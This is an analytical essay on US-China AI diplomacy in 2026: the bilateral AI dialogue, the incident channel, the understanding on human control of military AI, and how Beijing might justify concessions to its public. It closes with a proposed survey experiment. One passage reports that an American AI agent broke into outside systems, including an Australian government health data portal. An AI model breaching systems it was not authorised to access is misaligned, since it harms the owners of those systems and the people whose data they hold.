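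Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month produced a list of eight outcomes. In the seventh, the two sides set up the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to discuss AI's risks and benefits, according to the text in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). They also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House published almost the same text but called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

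Trump proposed the name change because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like it. Beijing's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the ministry replied that China "respects the US side's wording" and kept writing "AI". Each government could thus present the agreement at home using its own term.

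The dialogue commits Beijing only to talk. The incident channel comes closer to a concession because it would require disclosure. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring big AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to tell each other about.

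On 10 November Bessent said that the two countries also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). Six days later, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent announced that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

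Beijing's version was vaguer. Xinhua reported that Xi had called on both countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). The Chinese account of the meeting mentioned no limits on military systems (Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). Neither government put the understanding into a written statement after the talks (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

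The governments scheduled another round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but there seems to be no public report that it took place. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with the tariff cuts and the trade truce still to settle.

### Which justifications would carry over

The table ranks the justifications from most to least promising for AI. No one has tested them on the same AI concession, so the ranking is a judgement about how closely each experiment resembles one.

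| Justification | Result with Chinese respondents | AI counterpart | Strength of the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching American steps | 76 percent approved of China's tariff cut when Washington matched it, 63 percent when Washington did nothing | Both countries accept the same tests or reporting duties | Fairly strong |
| United Nations forum | Accepting UN mediation raised approval of a retreat | China accepts a duty that a UN body has agreed | Moderate |
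| China led | Some win frames reduced the loss from de-escalating | The agreement adopts something China proposed | Moderate, if Washington does not contradict it |
| Peaceful or responsible identity | Peaceful identity raised approval; nobody tested responsibility | Humans keep control of weapons; a responsible power manages AI risks | Moderate for military AI, weak elsewhere |
| Development costs | Citing the harm of conflict raised approval | Accidents or an AI arms race would damage the economy | Weak for limits on AI, better for accident prevention |

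**Matching American steps.** Quek and Yeung's tariff experiment is the best guide to concessions that match American ones, because it concerned China and the United States and involved no military threat. Beijing can describe such an exchange in terms it already uses. Both governments agreed in September to build relations on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that reciprocity means equal sovereignty "with no hierarchy", and that fairness means rejecting contests that one side wins and the other loses (Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*).

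Equal concessions are harder to show in AI than in tariffs. Identical reporting duties look fair, but Chinese citizens might also consider the chip restrictions that Washington tightened three days before the Shenzhen meeting. In the tariff experiment, half a concession from Washington raised Chinese approval hardly more than no concession did. If people see that both countries face tests but only China faces chip controls, they may think the exchange is a bad deal.

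Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* reports that in December, American AI companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the White House agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and set minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. Beijing could require similar audits of Chinese companies and present them as matching the American measures. But the American companies did not sign as a favour to China, so the Chinese public might not see an exchange. Beijing would then lose some of the benefit of reciprocity, though it would also look less like it had backed down.

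Justifying a concession by pointing to a United Nations forum fits what Beijing has said for years. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative supported discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI (quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024)). Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 again made the UN the main channel, along with tiered management of AI risks and a system for testing models. At the Shanghai conference where Beijing released the plan, Premier Li Qiang said countries should form a framework with "broad consensus as soon as possible" (MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026)). When a journalist asked in September 2026 whether the dialogue with Washington was enough, Guo returned to the UN's role (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*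 (2026)).

In the Diaoyu experiment, UN mediation let the leader defer to somebody other than Japan. A UN rule on AI would similarly let Beijing accept an obligation from the whole membership instead of from Washington. But the actual talks are bilateral, and Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). The forums that Beijing can readily use are more like the August meeting on AI and human development in Xi'an, which the UN deputy secretary-general attended, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026). A UN justification may therefore work better for obligations that China accepts alongside other countries than for anything it agrees with Washington.

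Chinese state media and commentators have already tried a blunt version of the claim that China led. Before Xi's visit, they said Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing its lead, according to Asia Times (2026). That resembles the win frames in Koo and Quek's experiment, but an American official can easily contradict it.

If the two governments ever agree on testing before release, Beijing can claim that it proposed something similar earlier. Its 2023 initiative called for "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels". This claim would be harder to dispute than a claim to have won, because it would not require the United States to have lost anything and American officials could hardly deny that the document exists. It is unknown whether it would please people as much, because Koo and Quek tested descriptions of trade de-escalation, not claims to have proposed an idea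 first.

**Peaceful or responsible identity.** The appeal to peacefulness fits military AI well. Beijing can say that a peaceful country keeps humans in charge of its weapons, and it has already asked countries, in an official statement that MIRI collected, to ensure that "autonomous machine killing does not occur". For civilian AI, Beijing talks more about responsibility. Guo said that China plays a "constructive and responsible part" in global AI governance.

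Nobody has tested that wording on the Chinese public, but it should suit a shared rule on AI better than a retreat over islands. It could also lead people to expect more of the government, as it did among respondents in the peacekeeping survey who called China a great power.

**Development costs.** This justification had good support in the territorial disputes, but it may work against concessions on AI. A leader can say that a war over islands would ruin the economy, whereas one who agrees to limit the training of AI models has to explain why slowing a source of growth would help it. Opponents of the limit can also use the development argument. Beijing's usual formula, to promote AI's development and improve its governance, avoids choosing between the two.

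The argument works better for preventing accidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave VOA the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A duty to report such incidents has an obvious economic benefit and costs companies little. Beijing could also include an AI concession in a trade package, because the AI talks began as part of the trade consultations. The public might then weigh the concession against the tariff truce, which the two governments extended to 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

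### What American ultimatums and victory claims would do

An American ultimatum would probably undermine several of these justifications. If Washington threatened sanctions unless China opened its models to testing, Beijing would struggle to present the tests as its own idea, and a matching American step would look like a reward for complying. The threat might still succeed, and making it privately would do less political damage in Beijing unless it leaked.

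American leaders are more likely to claim victory than to issue ultimatums, because they also have a public to please. After the trade deal of late 2025, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) called the deal "a massive victory" and opened its list of terms with what China had promised. China's commerce ministry described the arrangements made in the same weeks as a way for the two countries to address each other's concerns. Similarly, after the May 2026 summit, the White House named rare earths, the minerals whose export China had restricted, while the main Chinese account left them out (Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*).

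Beijing seems to manage such boasts by publishing a text that omits the embarrassing item. That works when the Chinese public reads only the Chinese text, but it is less reliable on AI, because American technology news travels widely and some of the boasts concern China's standing as an AI power. Trump told reporters in September that the United States was well ahead of China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Bessent said Chinese chipmakers were probably "many years behind" in the same interview in which he announced the Shenzhen understanding. Neither man was claiming that China had given way on safety, but a respondent who cares about status could easily hear a concession and a claim of superiority as one message.

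The September announcement is a better model for Washington than Bessent's interview. In September the two governments published matching obligations at about the same time, and neither text presented one side as the winner. In November Bessent announced a Chinese commitment that Beijing had not published. Chinese officials could confirm an American claim or say nothing, and neither would help them present the commitment as China's own decision.

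AI incidents could do some of the same damage. American AI agents have already broken into outside systems. Australia, for example, has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, VOA reports. If an American agent broke into a Chinese system and Washington reported it through the new channel, Beijing would have another foreign offense to explain to its public. In the experiments by Dafoe and colleagues, reminders of recent American provocations lowered approval of the Chinese government. Both governments would therefore be tempted to keep the channel's messages secret, even when publishing them would help other countries protect themselves.

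### Would an easy concession be easy to abandon?

A sceptic in Washington might object that if Beijing can make a concession without upsetting anyone, it can also drop it without upsetting anyone. This is partly right, because in Fearon's theory a signal is informative when an insincere government would not accept the political damage of sending it. If a justification removes the damage a concession would do at home, Washington learns less from the concession about whether Beijing means to comply.

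A good justification can reduce what a Chinese leader loses with the public by announcing an AI concession, but it doesn't by itself make him more likely to keep it. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that he would lose 3 by announcing the concession with no justification and 1 with a good one, and that he could gain 4 by breaking it a year later. He would keep the promise if the public would punish him by 5 for breaking it, and break it if the punishment were only 1, regardless of how he announced it. The size of that punishment depends mostly on whether people can tell that he has broken the promise.

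The justification a leader gives may still affect that punishment. A leader who justified limits as good for the economy can drop them when the economy seems to need it, more easily than one who said that a responsible great power keeps its word. Limits justified as a match for American concessions fall in between, because American non-compliance would give Beijing an excuse to stop, which also gives Washington a reason to comply.

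The objection applies most strongly to what the governments have agreed so far. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI sets no test that citizens or foreign governments could use to tell whether either side had broken it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In the earlier experiments, the Chinese public tolerated bluster that committed the government to nothing, and it may be just as tolerant of a vague promise of restraint. Precise published terms would make a breach more visible, but public disapproval on the scale of the peacekeeping result would still be unlikely to hold a government to limits it badly wants to escape. Compliance would have to depend mostly on monitoring and the prospect of losing the other side's cooperation.

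### An experiment that would test these inferences

The experiment would need about 7,650 Chinese adults, in nine randomly assigned groups of 850. Each group except the one whose government refuses would read the same core story, labelled as imaginary:

*China and the United States are both developing very powerful AI models. China agrees that outside experts may test the most powerful Chinese models for safety before companies release them. The United States has not said whether it will accept such tests.*

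Testing before release is a sensible concession to use, because Bessent has said that the two governments expect to discuss it, and it is demanding enough for some people to object. The groups would differ as follows.

| Group | What respondents read | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Refusal | China declines, and each country tests its own models | Group 2 |
| 2. Plain concession | The core story only | |
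| 3. Development | "A serious AI accident would damage China's economy." | Group 2 |
| 4. Responsibility | "China is a responsible great power and does its part." | Group 2 |
| 5. United Nations | "The tests follow rules that United Nations members have agreed." | Group 2 |
| 6. Matching | The United States accepts the same tests | Group 2 |
| 7. China led | "The tests follow a proposal that China made in 2023." | Group 2 |
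| 8. Ultimatum | "The United States had threatened sanctions on Chinese AI companies unless China agreed." | Group 2 |
| 9. Matching with a boast | The United States accepts the same tests, and its president tells Americans that they have won | Group 6 |

In group 1, China refuses to concede, a condition the tariff experiment lacked. Comparing groups 1 and 2 would show whether conceding lowers public support for the government. If it doesn't, there is little loss for the justifications to reduce.

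All respondents would then answer "Do you approve or disapprove of how our country handled this matter?" on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. The question is about the country, as in Quek and Yeung's survey, so the answers can be compared with theirs. The researchers should report both the share who approve and the share who disapprove, since one can change without the other.

With 850 people in each group, the experiment would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 65 and 73 percent approval, even after a strict correction for making eight comparisons. The matching American tariff cut raised approval by 13 points, and the experiment would be unlikely to miss an effect of that size. It would probably miss smaller effects, such as a 3-point drop in approval from a boast.

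The survey should also measure attitudes that might divide the public. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has tested questions on whether AI is an opportunity or a risk, and on whether a country should work with others to solve global problems even at some cost to its sovereignty. Researchers should ask respondents these questions a week before they read the story, because asking about sovereignty just beforehand would encourage everyone to read it as a story about sovereignty.

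A second stage would test the objection about easy concessions. Half of the people in groups 2 to 9 would read that a year later the tests are continuing, and the other half that China has stopped admitting the experts. Everyone would then answer the same question again. The difference between the halves would show how much leaders lose with the public by breaking the promise. If the objection is right, this loss is smaller in the justified groups than in group 2. With the five justified groups pooled, the comparison would have a margin of error of about 7 points either way. That is precise enough to show whether a good justification nearly eliminates a loss as large as the one found in the peacekeeping survey, but not whether it reduces that loss by a third.
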